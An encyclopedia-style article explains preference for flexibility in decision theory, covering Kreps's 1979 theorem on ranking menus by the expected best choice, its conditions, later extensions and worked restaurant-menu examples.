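# Preference for flexibility: ranking menus by the best choice expected from them

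## What does it mean to rank menus by the best choice expected from them?

In economics and decision theory, a person has a preference for flexibility when she values keeping options open, including options she will probably never use. The economist David Kreps gave the idea its standard mathematical form in 1979, using a model in which a person first picks a set of options and later chooses one of them.

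Kreps uses the example of choosing a restaurant. A diner who books a table today chooses the menu she will order from tonight, and she picks her meal once she is there. She may well prefer one restaurant to another even though she would most likely order the same dish at both. The theory explains why this preference can be reasonable.

An *option* is a single thing she can end up with, such as a meal here, or a lottery or plan of action in other applications. A *menu* is any nonempty set of options from which she will choose later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, called a menu an "opportunity set". The theorist observes her ranking of menus, meaning which of any two she would rather have, or that she is indifferent between them, but not what she eventually orders.

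### When she already knows what she will want

Suppose she is certain tonight will be a steak night. Then each meal z has one utility, u(z), and a menu x is worth exactly as much as the best thing on it:

v(x) = max { u(z) : z in x }

The best meal on a combined menu was already on one of the two original menus, so the union of two menus is worth exactly as much as the better one. Since steak is her favorite, a place that serves steak and chicken is worth no more to her than a place that serves only steak, and adding forty other dishes doesn't change that. She might pay a good deal to switch from a chicken shop to a steakhouse, but once steak is on the menu she would pay nothing for more dishes, because she places no value on flexibility.

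Kreps calls this property "revealed preference" and uses it as the benchmark from which he departs. Her ranking does satisfy a weaker condition, *monotonicity*, which says that a menu is at least as good as each of its subsets, so extra options never hurt. This is a substantive assumption, since a dieter who would rather not have dessert on the menu violates it. But it leaves open whether extra options ever help when they are not her favorites.

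### When she does not

Now suppose she is unsure which meal she will want tonight. She will want steak with probability 0.9 and chicken with probability 0.1, and she will know which by the time the waiter comes. The meal she wants gives her utility 1, and the other gives her 0.

| Menu | If she wants steak (0.9) | If she wants chicken (0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| steak only | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
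| chicken only | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| steak and chicken | 1 | 1 | 1 |

She ranks the combined menu above either of its parts. She is disappointed at a steakhouse one night in ten, and at a chicken shop on the other nine. With both dishes available, she can always order the one she prefers that night. Fixed utilities for steak and chicken could not produce this ranking, because the combined menu would always tie with the better part.

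A *taste*, in this literature, is one possible later utility function over the options. (Another name for it is "subjective state", since it is something about the chooser that an outsider has no way to look up.) Write U(z, s) for the utility of option z under taste s, and π(s) for the probability of that taste. The value of a menu is then

v(x) = Σₛ π(s) · max { U(z, s) : z in x }

For each taste s, some option on the menu has the highest utility. The *expected best choice* is the average of these highest utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the tastes. A person who ranks menus by the best choice expected from them ranks them by this average. A known taste is the special case with only one s.

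Monotonicity holds because adding options to a menu cannot lower the maximum under any taste, so it cannot lower the average of the maxima. The union of two menus x and y is worth more than either alone only when possible tastes disagree about which menu contains the best option. Under each taste, the best option in the union is the better of the two menus' best options. So the union is worth more than x only if, under some taste with positive probability, y contains something better than everything in x, and it is worth more than y only if the reverse holds under another such taste.

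The premium also depends on what is already on the menu. If steak gives utility 0.5, instead of 0, on the nights when she wants chicken, the steakhouse is worth 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. The combined menu is still worth 1, so adding chicken to steak is now worth 0.05 instead of 0.1. The premium falls because steak has become a tolerable substitute on those nights, even though she wants chicken as much as before.

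### The price of ordering in advance

The formula takes the maximum first and the average second. Reversing the order gives the value of a different arrangement, in which she has to name her meal when she books:

max { Σₛ π(s) · U(z, s) : z in x }

In the original steak and chicken example she would order steak, for an expected utility of 0.9. Waiting gives her 1.

Waiting to learn your taste before choosing never lowers expected utility. Under every taste, the best option on the menu is at least as good as any given option z, so the average utility from choosing the best option under each taste is at least the average utility of z. This holds for every z on the menu, including the one with the highest average utility, so the average of the maximum is at least the maximum of the average. The two are equal exactly when a single option is best, or tied for best, under every taste that has positive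 probability.

The difference between them, here 0.1, is the value of keeping the choice open. This value also appears in decision analysis. In *Decision Flexibility*, Chávez and Shachter (1995) consider someone who must commit to one action before an uncertain quantity is known. They define the "brittleness" of an action as its expected shortfall from whatever would have been best in hindsight. Steak has a brittleness of 0.1 and chicken a brittleness of 0.9. They prove that the action with the highest expected utility is always the least brittle, because each action's brittleness is its expected utility subtracted from the same expected hindsight best. The gap between waiting and ordering ahead is therefore the brittleness of the best advance order, which is the shortfall that remains however well one chooses a single meal.

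This helps to separate two meanings of flexibility. If the menu also includes pasta, which gives her 0.95 whatever her mood, then pasta has an expected utility of 0.95 and a brittleness of 0.05. She should order it if she must order ahead. If she can wait until she knows her mood, she will never order it, because either the steak or the chicken will be better. The pasta is flexible in that it does well across circumstances, while the menu of steak and chicken is flexible in that it lets her respond to them. That menu is worth more than the pasta (1 against 0.95), even though each dish on it is worse on average.

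George Stigler's 1939 example, as Chávez and Shachter present it, is closer to the pasta. Two factories have their lowest cost at the same level of output. Plant A is cheaper at that level, but its costs climb more steeply on either side. Plant B costs a little more there but keeps costs reasonably low over a wide range of output, so a firm unsure of how much it will produce may sensibly build B. Chávez and Shachter comment that ordinary expected utility already accounts for this flexibility "for free". It also accounts for the menu premium, provided the model includes the later choice. Someone who averages her tastes first, and then treats the average as a taste she will actually have, gets 0.9 for steak and 0.1 for chicken and concludes that the second dish adds nothing.

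All this assumes she learns her taste before she orders. If she arrived as unsure as when she booked, she would order steak every time and the combined menu would be worth 0.9 again. In *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, Jones and Ostroy (1984) developed a general model in which the value of flexibility depends on how much information the agent expects to receive.

### Before 1979

Economists had long argued that uncertainty makes flexibility valuable. Hart (1937) applied the point to business plans in *Anticipations, Business Planning, and the Cycle*, and treated "liquidity" as the response to uncertainty about the capital market in particular. He followed it with a short book, *Anticipations, uncertainty, and dynamic planning* (1940). Thomas Marschak and Richard Nelson took up Stigler's line of thought in 1962. In this tradition, the analyst states explicitly what the firm does not know, then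 derives how much slack it should leave in its plans.

Tjalling Koopmans considered uncertainty about a person's own future preferences rather than about the world. Koopmans (1962), *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, circulated as a discussion paper and came out in a collected volume two years later. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans described it as an attempt to give formal expression to a present preference for flexibility in future preferences. Those future preferences might be between different goods at the same date, or between the same goods spread differently over time. He had planners in mind as much as diners. In the study week's discussion, he gave the example of a country that builds a capital stock suited to many kinds of production, even though a more specialized one would be cheaper if anybody knew what the country would want to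 produce. The planner gives up something now to "leave open more doors in the future". Koopmans said that his speculations "did not carry very far". He thought the idea was difficult to formalize, but that the need for it was strong enough to justify more work.

A decade later the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen ran into the same difficulty at Bell Laboratories. In *On The Uncertainty of Future Preferences*, Witsenhausen (1974) pointed out that people in 1973 did not judge American energy policy by the standards of 1953, and that a planner in 1953 should have expected some such change, though not necessarily its direction or extent. He suggested that planners in practice treat current preferences as permanent, optimize, and repeat the exercise when preferences change. The danger is that they make an early commitment that later looks disastrous and is expensive to undo. He noted that a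 sensible decision maker may reject the plan that is "optimal" under present preferences for one that leaves more room to adjust, and he took this as a sign that such people recognize the problem intuitively.

Witsenhausen also proposed a remedy, the "hindsight criterion", which is to choose now so as to maximize the expected value of the utility function one will hold at the end. This is closely related to the expected best choice. He recognized that the planner would need a model of how opinion will evolve, which control theory cannot supply. He also warned about adding up the valuations held at different dates, because each utility function has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so the sum depends on how one scales them.

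Steven Goldman had meanwhile used the formula to address an old puzzle in monetary economics, which is why anyone holds money when other assets pay more. He treats a portfolio as a menu, since what a saver holds today determines which spending plans she can afford later, and she doesn't yet know which she will want. In a simplified example, 100 in cash can buy 100 of goods either next month or next year, while a bond costing 100 pays 110, but only next year. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that she will care only about spending next month, and otherwise she will care only about spending next year, with utility equal to the amount spent. Cash is worth 100 to her in either case, while the bond is worth 0.9 × 110 = 99 on average. She therefore holds cash, even though the bond pays ten percent more and she will probably want to spend next year.

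Real savers hold both, and richer versions of the model can produce this behavior. Fraser, in *On Random Preferences, Future Flexibility and the Demand for Illiquid Assets*, extended Goldman's model to two assets besides money. The asset with the highest yield to maturity is also the least flexible, because the saver can buy any amount of it but cannot divide it afterwards. She always buys some of it alongside money at the start, whether or not she can cash it in early.

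From Hart to Goldman, the theorist writes down what the person is unsure about, attaches probabilities, and shows that flexibility is worth something to her. Kreps instead starts from her ranking of menus alone, with no list of possible moods, no probabilities, and no assumption that she could say what she is unsure of. He uses a few conditions on the ranking to work out when one can explain it *as if* she were "uncertain about future tastes" and valued each menu by the best choice she expects from it. He therefore derives the possible tastes from the ranking rather than assuming them at the start. In the steak and chicken example, if an observer knows only that she ranks the combined menu strictly above each dish alone, any explanation of this form has to include at least one taste that favors steak and at least one that favors chicken.

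## Which rankings of menus have this form?

When the list of options is finite, two conditions settle the matter. Take a diner who can compare any two menus and whose comparisons are transitive: if she likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as w, then she likes x at least as much as w. Kreps proved that some finite set of tastes s, with utilities U(z, s), makes the total

v(x) = Σₛ max { U(z, s) : z in x }

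order the menus exactly as she does if and only if her ranking has these properties:

1. Monotonicity: extra options never make a menu worse.
2. Ordinal submodularity: if a menu x is exactly as good as the union of x and y, then for every menu w, the union of x and w is exactly as good as the union of x, y and w.

This is Kreps's Theorem 1. The formula has no probabilities because each one can be multiplied into the corresponding utility. For example, a taste with probability 0.9 and utility 1 for steak contributes 0.9 to the total, as does a taste with an unweighted utility of 0.9 for steak.

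The second condition implies, for example, that if adding chicken to a steak-only menu is worth nothing to her, then adding chicken to a longer menu that includes steak is worth nothing either. Whatever made the chicken superfluous is still on the longer menu. The condition is "ordinal" because it refers only to ties between menus, not to how much more one is worth than another. *Ordinal notions of submodularity* (2008) compares two versions that essentially go back to Kreps with a weakened form of a condition from Milgrom and Shannon's work on how best choices shift with circumstances. All three are equivalent for transitive, monotone rankings, so the exact wording makes little difference.

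### A ranking that no set of tastes can produce

Suppose there are three dishes, a, b and c. A diner prefers the menu with all three to any other menu, and she is indifferent among the rest. Her ranking is monotone, but it fails the second condition because {a} is exactly as good as {a, b}, while {a, b, c} is better than {a, c}.

To see why no tastes could lie behind this, suppose some did. The tie between {a} and {a, b} would mean that

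Σₛ [ max { U(a, s), U(b, s) } − U(a, s) ] = 0

No term in this sum can be negative, so every term is zero, and a is at least as good as b under every taste. Removing b from {a, b, c} therefore cannot lower the best available utility under any taste, because a is still there. The menus {a, b, c} and {a, c} would then have to tie, but she doesn't rank them equally. The same argument works for any menus x, y and w, so every ranking of this form satisfies ordinal submodularity.

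For this diner, b and c are valuable only together. That makes sense for someone collecting a set, but someone who will eat one dish has no use for the combination itself.

The condition applies only when x ties with the union of x and y. If a ranking treats every additional dish as a strict improvement, that happens only when x already contains y, and then the condition holds automatically. So every such ranking has this form, however strange it is otherwise.

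### Building the tastes out of ties

The harder half of the theorem is to take a ranking that satisfies both conditions and construct tastes that explain it. An example is the ranking of the earlier diner, who chooses among steak, chicken and pasta. Her probabilities and utilities rank the menus in this order, from best to worst: all three dishes (tied with steak and chicken); steak and pasta; chicken and pasta; pasta alone; steak alone; chicken alone.

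Kreps first defines a menu x as *dominating* a menu y when x is exactly as good as the union of x and y, so that someone who has x would gain nothing from also having y. Every menu dominates its own subsets. The only other case in the example is that the menu of steak and chicken dominates every menu that includes pasta.

Domination is transitive. Suppose x dominates y and y dominates w. Then y ties with the union of y and w. By the second condition, adding x to both menus preserves the tie, so the union of x and y ties with the union of all three. Since x ties with the union of x and y, it also ties with the union of all three. The union of x and w contains x and is contained in the union of all three, so by monotonicity it ties with x too, which means x dominates w. Similar steps show that a menu that dominates both y and w also dominates their union.

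Because of this last property, each menu x has a largest menu that it dominates, which Kreps writes as f(x). It consists of x and every option that would add nothing to x, and it is exactly as good as x. The function f is a closure operator, which means that f(x) always contains x, applying f a second time changes nothing, and adding options to x never removes any from f(x). A menu x is *closed* if it equals its closure, f(x), so that adding any other option would improve it. Of the seven menus in the example, only the menu of steak and chicken is not closed, because its closure also includes the pasta.

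If one closed menu lies strictly inside another, the larger one is strictly better. If they were tied, the smaller would dominate the larger, so its closure, which is the smaller menu itself, would have to contain the larger menu.

Kreps now introduces one taste for each closed menu s. Under that taste every option in s has the same negative utility, w(s), and every option outside s has utility 0. It is a taste for anything except the dishes in s. The best available utility is w(s) if the whole menu lies inside s, and 0 if even one dish lies outside. Adding up over the tastes gives

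v(x) = the sum of w(s) over all closed menus s that contain x

A closed menu contains x exactly when it contains f(x), so x and f(x) receive the same value. The remaining step is to choose weights that rank the closed menus correctly.

The procedure runs from the best closed menu downward. At each step, add up the weights already assigned to the closed menus that strictly contain the current one. All of these are strictly better, so they already have weights. Then choose a value for the current menu that is lower than this total and also lower than every value assigned to a better menu. The menu's own weight is the difference between the chosen value and the total, and it is negative. Tied closed menus receive the same value, which causes no trouble because neither contains the other. One set of weights for the example is:

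| Closed menu | Total weight of larger closed menus containing it | Own weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| steak, chicken, pasta | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| steak, pasta | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| chicken, pasta | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| pasta | −4 | −1 | −5 |
| steak | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| chicken | −3 | −4 | −7 |

The menu of steak and chicken is not closed, and the only closed menu that contains it is the full one, so its value is −1. The tie at the top is therefore correct, and so is the rest of the order.

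The weights can all be equal in a more symmetric case, where a person ranks menus drawn from three options purely by the number of items. Every extra item improves a menu, so all seven nonempty menus are closed, and a weight of −1 on each is enough. The full menu is contained only in itself, so its value is −1. A two-item menu is contained in itself and the full menu, so its value is −2. A one-item menu is contained in itself, two pairs and the full menu, so its value is −4. These values rise with the number of items, as they should. With n options, the same weights give a menu of k items the value −2ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

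Nobody would recognize these tastes as moods. For example, a person who ranks menus by counting their items has probably never craved "anything except a and b". Kreps described his approach as descriptive, and that is the right way to read the construction. It is not evidence that the person has these tastes in mind, or that a sensible person ought to satisfy the two conditions.

### Does it matter that the utilities are added?

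Ranking menus by the expected best choice means averaging the best utilities across tastes, which looks like a strong assumption. Someone might combine those utilities in another way, such as by multiplying them. Kreps's Theorem 1′ allows for this by replacing the sum with any strictly increasing aggregator. An aggregator is a function that turns the list of best utilities, one for each taste, into a single value for the menu. It is strictly increasing if that value rises whenever the best utility rises under at least one taste and falls under none.

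With finitely many options, allowing any strictly increasing aggregator adds no new rankings. The argument about a, b and c still holds. If x ties with the union of x and y, then y improves on x under no taste, so it cannot improve on any menu that contains x. Every ranking with an ordinal representation therefore satisfies the two conditions, and by Theorem 1 it can also be represented as a sum, though possibly over different tastes.

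This is because a ranking fixes the order of the values but not the distances between them. For the person who counts items, the values 0, 1 and 3 for menus of one, two and three items represent her ranking, but they cannot be a sum of maxima, because in such a sum the gain from an extra option never grows as the menu grows. The values −4, −2 and −1 represent the same ranking and can be written as a sum of maxima.

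Nehring's *Preference For Flexibility And Freedom Of Choice In A Savage Framework* gives a "simple and intuitive proof" of Kreps's theorem using a version of Möbius inversion, which undoes sums of this kind. For any values on the closed menus, exactly one set of weights reproduces them. Each menu's weight is its value minus the total weight of the closed menus that strictly contain it. Badly spaced values make some of those weights positive. Since only the order of the values matters, one can respace them until every weight below the top is negative, as the downward procedure does.

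The same freedom also allows representations with increasing gains. In *Infinite supermodularity and preferences*, Chateauneuf, Vergopoulos and Zhang showed that any complete ranking of a finite lattice in which more is always strictly better has an infinitely supermodular numerical representation. (A lattice is an ordered structure with a counterpart to union and intersection.) Infinite supermodularity is a strong condition under which gains grow as the set grows, and so do the higher-order differences between gains. A person's ranking of finite menus therefore cannot establish that extra options bring her diminishing returns in any quantitative sense. That claim requires evidence about the size of the gains.

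### Which tastes will serve, and how many

Kreps's Theorem 2 identifies the collections of tastes that can explain a given ranking in the ordinal sense. They are the collections for which x dominates y exactly when, under every taste in the collection, the best option in x is at least as good as the best option in y. Each of them explains the ranking with some strictly increasing aggregator.

Passing is enough because her ranking then always moves in the same direction as the list of best utilities, which is all an increasing aggregator requires. If x does at least as well as y under every taste, then x dominates y, and by monotonicity x is at least as good as y. If x also does strictly better under some taste, then y does not dominate x, so the union of the two is strictly better than y. Since x ties with that union, x is also strictly better than y.

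The seven tastes from the construction represent the ranking of the person who counts items. So do three simpler tastes, each of which gives utility 1 to one item and 0 to the other two. Adding up each taste's highest utility on a menu gives the number of items on it. The ranking therefore does not determine the tastes, and Kreps's construction can use many more of them than are necessary.

Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications*, worked out the smallest number of tastes needed. They build on a result that any closure operator on a finite set is the overlap of simpler ones, each of which comes from a single ranking of the options. When a diner's taste is known, the closure of a menu is every option no better than the best one on it. The closure of {pasta} is pasta and chicken on a steak night, and pasta and steak on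 a chicken night. These overlap only in pasta, so for a diner who doesn't know which night it will be, the closure of {pasta} is {pasta} itself. The closure of {steak, chicken} is the full menu on both nights, so it is the full menu for her too.

They first set aside every closed menu that is the overlap of other closed menus, because any tastes that account for the others account for it too. In the example, {pasta} drops out because it is the overlap of {steak, pasta} and {chicken, pasta}. The closed menus belonging to a single taste are nested, each inside the next, so their count is the smallest number of nested chains that can cover the remaining closed menus. By a theorem of the mathematician Robert Dilworth, this number equals the width, which is the size of the largest collection of the remaining menus in which no menu contains another.

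For the diner that number is two. One chain runs from chicken alone, to chicken and pasta, to all three dishes, and corresponds to a taste that ranks steak first, pasta second and chicken last. The other chain starts from steak and gives the opposite taste. Using only ties and inclusions, the method thus reduces six artificial tastes to the two moods that generated the ranking. If each taste can only divide dishes into acceptable and unacceptable, as in Kreps's construction, the smallest number is four. For the person who counts items, the width is three, so the three simple tastes are the fewest possible.

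These minimum counts apply to the ordinal form, and a sum sometimes needs more tastes. Suppose a diner will want either red or white wine. When she wants red, R3 is better than R2, R2 is better than R1, and every white is equally bad. When she wants white, the order is W3, W2, W1, and every red is equally bad. She makes three comparisons between menus of one red and one white:

- {R1, W2} is better than {R2, W1}.
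- {R2, W3} is better than {R3, W2}.
- {R3, W1} is better than {R1, W3}.

A strictly increasing aggregator can produce all three comparisons, because in each pair one menu has the better red and the other has the better white, but a sum over her two moods can't. If we write the first two comparisons as inequalities between sums of utilities and add them, R2 and W2 cancel. This leaves R1 plus W3 greater than R3 plus W1, which contradicts the third comparison. Theorem 1 still guarantees that some sum represents her ranking, but that sum must include more than two tastes.

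All of these counts assume that the observer knows the entire ranking. With ten dishes there are 1,023 menus, so collecting the entire ranking is impractical. Payró (2019), in *Revealed Preference and the Subjective State Space Hypothesis*, studied what follows from a limited number of choices, each showing a strict preference for one menu over another. If any collection of tastes can explain T such choices by a sum of maxima, then a collection of at most T tastes can. When there are at least T options, some sets of T choices require all T tastes. For example, suppose a person chooses a menu of five dishes over each of the five menus that omit one dish. Each choice reveals a taste under which the missing dish is the unique favorite among the five, so there must be at least five tastes.

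Theorem 1 also makes it easy to check whether such data have any explanation of this kind when the options are plain dishes. The check is to combine the observed choices with the rule that a larger menu beats each of its proper subsets, and then look for a cycle. If there is no cycle, these comparisons can be extended to a complete ranking without ties, and every such ranking that respects the rule has the form. If there is a cycle, the choices violate monotonicity or transitivity. So strict choices that are consistent with monotonicity and transitivity can never show a violation of ordinal submodularity. To find one, an experimenter has to establish that a person is exactly indifferent between two menus, which is much harder to observe than a choice.

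### Relaxing the conditions

Some people prefer smaller menus, like a dieter who wants no dessert on offer. Gorno (2016), in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, showed that additive representations exist on finite sets without either of Kreps's two conditions. Some tastes then enter the sum with a negative sign, however. The best option under such a taste counts against the menu, as it might if the person choosing the menu expected to be tempted by that option.

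This scheme can represent the diner who is impressed only by all three dishes, whom no ordinary set of tastes can explain. She has three positive tastes, each with utility 1 for a different dish and 0 for the others. Together they contribute the number of dishes on the menu. She also has three negative tastes, each with utility 0 for a different dish and 1 for the others. Together they subtract 2 for a single dish and 3 for any longer menu. The result is −1 for one or two dishes and 0 for all three, which matches her ranking. This takes six tastes. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique give a general limit of 2(2ⁿ − 1) for n options, which is 14 for three.

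If negative tastes are allowed, an additive formula fits every complete and transitive ranking of finite menus, so the formula alone does not restrict behavior. In the finite case, Kreps's two conditions hold exactly when all the signs can be positive. Tastes can be counted for the wider class of rankings too. According to *Subjective States and Revealed Preferences* (2018), the smallest number needed for a suitably defined aggregation is the width of a family of "focal menus" derived from the ranking.

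The assumption of completeness, that a diner can compare every pair of menus, can also be questioned. She may be quite sure that a menu of steak and chicken is better than steak alone and yet have no view on steak alone against chicken alone. Chambers, Miller and Yenmez dropped this assumption in *Closure and preferences*. They found that, given a few mild conditions, her preferences satisfy Kreps's axiom exactly when there is a closure operator such that she likes x at least as much as y if and only if the closure of x contains the closure of y. She then likes one menu at least as much as another exactly when the first dominates the second. A complete ranking must also compare menus that do not dominate each other, and the weights in Kreps's construction encode those comparisons.

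### Infinitely many options

Many menus in economics are infinite, such as the menu of all bundles a consumer can buy within a budget. The two conditions are not enough for infinite menus, so Kreps adds continuity conditions. Two examples show what can go wrong without them.

Suppose there are infinitely many dishes, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A diner is indifferent among all finite menus, indifferent among all infinite ones, and prefers any infinite menu to any finite one. Her ranking satisfies both of Kreps's original conditions. But she is indifferent between {1} and {1, n} for every n, so if her ranking had this form, dish 1 would have to be at least as good as every other dish under every taste, except tastes of probability zero. The full list would then be worth no more than dish 1 alone, but she strictly prefers the full list. The construction fails at the closure because {1} dominates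 every finite menu but not the union of them all.

The second difficulty is that there may be no numerical function that represents the ranking. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and each extra option makes a menu strictly better. For every t above 0, the menu of all numbers up to and including t is then better than the menu of all numbers below t. Any value function would leave a gap between the values of these two menus, and the gaps for different t would not overlap. Each gap would contain a rational number. But there would be uncountably many gaps and there are only countably many rationals, so no value function exists, additive or otherwise.

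A ranking can have an ordinal representation but no additive one. Kreps gave an example, and a small construction shows how this happens. Suppose the dishes are the numbered ones again, plus one extra dish, a. A menu with numbered dishes scores 1 plus the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over those dishes, with the lowest-numbered dish counted twice if a is also on the menu. The menu {a} scores 0. Every added dish raises the score, so an ordinal representation exists, with one taste for each dish and the score as the aggregator.

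A tail is a menu of all the numbered dishes from some n onward. Adding a to the tail that starts at n gives a menu with score 1 + 3·2⁻ⁿ, which is still worse than the tail that starts at n − 1, with score 1 + 4·2⁻ⁿ. Suppose some sum or average of maxima represented this ranking. Then a would add some positive amount d to the menu of all the numbered dishes. It would add at least d to every tail, because removing other options from a menu cannot reduce what an option adds to it. Each step from one tail to the next would therefore lower the value by more than d. After enough steps the value would fall below that of {a}, but every tail is better than {a}, so no sum or average of maxima can represent this ranking.

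Kreps conjectured that the additive form would still exist for compact sets of options, given suitable continuity. (In a compact set, every infinite sequence of options has a subsequence that converges to an option in the set. The numbers from 0 to 1 are an example.) Continuity rules out the construction above, which gives some reason to find the conjecture plausible. Suppose the numbered dishes converged to a limiting dish that belonged to every tail. The tails would shrink toward the menu with only that dish, and if the ranking were continuous, adding a to this limiting menu would be worth nothing. By ordinal submodularity, a would then be worth nothing on any menu that included the limiting dish, so it could not improve the full list. This argument rules out one kind of counterexample but does not prove the conjecture.

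Kreps also left open a question about the ordinal form. If each taste is a continuous function of the options, and the aggregator is continuous too, the ranking of menus is continuous. He thought the converse reasonable but was "unable to supply a proof". His own construction yields utilities that are only lower semicontinuous, meaning they can drop suddenly at a point. Such a function may approach its highest level on a menu without reaching it, which leaves the person no best option to choose. Evren (2020), in *Preference for Flexibility*, proved the converse for compact metric spaces, meaning compact sets with a well-defined distance between options. Every taste is then continuous and has a best option on every compact menu, so the person can wait and then choose a favorite, as the usual interpretation requires. Evren also represents incomplete rankings with a collection of aggregators,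 where one menu is at least as good as another when all the aggregators agree that it is. The aggregators in this theorem need not be sums, so it does not settle the additive conjecture.

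## What does the form require beyond "more options are never worse"?

Monotonicity alone does not show that a ranking or a measure evaluates menus by the best choice expected from them. A person who averages over her possible tastes satisfies it, but so does a person who thinks only about the worst case. How much more is needed depends on whether one has only the ranking or also the numerical value of each menu.

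### Pessimists also prefer longer menus

Suppose a diner judges each menu by the mood that it serves worst:

v(x) = minₛ max { U(z, s) : z in x }

This is the *minmax value* of the menu. Adding a dish cannot lower the smallest of these maxima, just as it cannot lower their average, so the diner's ranking is monotone. Gorno and Natenzon (2018), in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, proved the converse, that every numerical representation of a monotone ranking equals the minmax value for some set of tastes.

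For finite menus, a short construction shows why. Given any monotone v, each menu y defines a taste that assigns utility v(y) to every option in y and the value of the full list to every other option. Like the tastes in Kreps's proof, this is a taste for anything except the options in y. Under it, the best utility available in a menu x is v(y) if x lies inside y, and the value of the full list otherwise. The taste defined by x itself therefore yields v(x), and by monotonicity no taste yields less, so the minimum across tastes is v(x).

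This reproduces the numbers as well as their order. In the original steak and chicken example, steak alone was worth 0.9, chicken alone 0.1 and both together 1. A pessimist assigns the same three values if steak is worth 0.9 and chicken 1 under one of her tastes, and steak is worth 1 and chicken 0.1 under the other. She uses no probabilities. So we cannot tell from the values of menus whether a person averages over her tastes or prepares for the worst one.

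Her later choice from the menu may be more informative. Gorno and Natenzon compared their pessimist with Haluk Ergin's 2003 model of costly contemplation, in which a person decides how much effort to put into working out her tastes before she chooses. They found that the two models imply different choices from the menu.

Pessimism also explains the diner who prefers the menu of a, b and c to every other menu and is indifferent among the rest. Suppose she has three possible moods, and in each a different dish has utility 1 and the others have utility 0. If any dish is missing, she imagines wanting that dish, so the menu is worth 0 to her. Only the full menu is worth 1. This explanation doesn't require her to value having a complete set, since she will still eat only one dish.

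### When an improvement under any taste counts

An improvement raises the minimum only if it helps in the worst mood. Adding b to a menu with only a helps this pessimist when she is in the mood for b. But the menu still has nothing for the mood for c, so its value stays at 0. With a strictly increasing aggregator, its value would rise.

A monotone ranking of finite menus has such an aggregator if it also satisfies ordinal submodularity. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini point out in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* that the aggregator can then be a sum, as in Kreps's Theorem 1.

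Some published measures satisfy monotonicity but fail ordinal submodularity. Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, describe one that Pattanaik and Xu proposed for the diversity of a set of objects. It is the smallest number of groups the objects can be sorted into so that all members of a group are similar to each other. Suppose x is similar to y, and y is similar to z, but x is not similar to z. Adding x to {y} leaves the count at one, but adding x to {y, z} raises it from one to two, because x and z cannot share a group. The measure never falls as the set grows, so it has the pessimist's form, but its ranking of sets cannot be a ranking by expected best choice.

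### Why the gains have to shrink

A ranking of menus fixes only the order of the numbers assigned to them, so one can often choose numbers that fit a sum of maxima. When the numbers are already given, for instance as amounts of money or by a formula, a measure v must satisfy more than the two conditions on rankings to be the expected value of the best choice.

The gain from adding an option z to a menu x is

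v(x with z added) − v(x) = Σₛ π(s) · max { 0, U(z, s) − the best utility in x under s }

Adding an option z to a menu raises the menu's value under each taste by the amount z beats the best option already there, or by nothing if z doesn't beat it. As the menu grows, its best option under each taste never gets worse, so each of these gains, and therefore their sum, stays the same or shrinks. This property is called *submodularity*.

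For the diner who gets 0.95 from pasta in either mood, adding pasta to a menu with only chicken raises the menu's value from 0.1 to 0.955. If the menu already has both chicken and steak, pasta adds nothing.

With four or more options, a measure can be monotone and submodular and still not be an expected best choice. Suppose there are four dishes, a, b, c and d, and a measure assigns the values 4, 5, 6 and 6 to menus of one, two, three and four dishes. The successive gains are 1, 1 and 0, so they are never negative and never grow. Adding d to {a} gains 1, and adding d to {a, b} also gains 1. If these gains were averages over tastes, b could not reduce d's advantage over a under any taste with positive probability, so b would be no better than a whenever d beat a. The same would hold for c. Then d would beat the best of a, b and c by as much as it beats a alone, and adding it to {a, b, c} would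 gain 1, but under this measure it gains 0.

### Splitting tastes into sets

We can get a complete test by splitting each taste into steps. On a steak night, the same diner gets utility 0 from chicken, 0.95 from pasta and 1 from steak. A menu provides the first 0.95 if it includes steak or pasta, and the last 0.05 only if it includes steak. The sets {steak, pasta} and {steak} are *upper level sets* of this taste, meaning that each contains all the options that give at least a certain utility.

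Say that a menu *meets* a set A if at least one of its options belongs to A. Splitting every taste in this way, multiplying each step by the probability of the taste, and adding the results gives

v(x) = constant + the sum of λ(A) over all the sets A that x meets

The weight λ(A) is the sum of the heights of the steps that belong to A, each multiplied by its probability, so it cannot be negative. Every menu overlaps the set of all options, so that set's weight can go into the constant. The constant can have either sign because the zero point of utility is arbitrary.

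| Set A | Calculation | Weight λ(A) |
|---|---|---|
| steak, pasta | 0.9 × 0.95 | 0.855 |
| steak | 0.9 × 0.05 | 0.045 |
| chicken, pasta | 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.095 |
| chicken | 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.005 |

Here the constant is 0. Pasta alone meets the two sets that contain it, so it is worth 0.855 + 0.095 = 0.95. Steak and chicken together meet all four sets and are worth 1.

The converse also holds. If no weight is negative, we can define a taste for each set A that gives utility λ(A) to the options in A and 0 to all others. Adding up the best utility each taste finds in a menu then gives v, apart from the constant. So a measure of finite menus is an expected best choice exactly when λ(A) is at least 0 for every set A other than the set of all options.

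To find the weights, start from the full list and see how much value is lost when some options go. Without the options in A, the rest of the list still meets every set that has a member outside A. The loss therefore comes only from sets that lie wholly inside A:

v(all options) − v(all options except those in A) = the sum of λ(B) over all nonempty sets B inside A

The weight on a single option is the loss from removing it. The weight on a pair is the loss from removing both options, minus their two single weights. The weights on larger sets follow in the same way, so v has only one set of weights. This procedure is *conjugate Möbius inversion*, which Nehring used to give a short proof of Kreps's theorem. Nehring took it from the theory of belief functions, in which a body of evidence can support a set of possibilities without dividing its support among them.

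The test separates two measures that rank menus of three options identically:

| Values of menus with 1, 2 and 3 items | Weight on each single option | Weight on each pair | Expected best choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 6 − 5 = 1 | (6 − 3) − 1 − 1 = 1 | yes |
| 0, 1, 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 | (3 − 0) − 2 − 2 = −1 | no |

The negative weights in the second row correspond to the negative tastes that Gorno allows.

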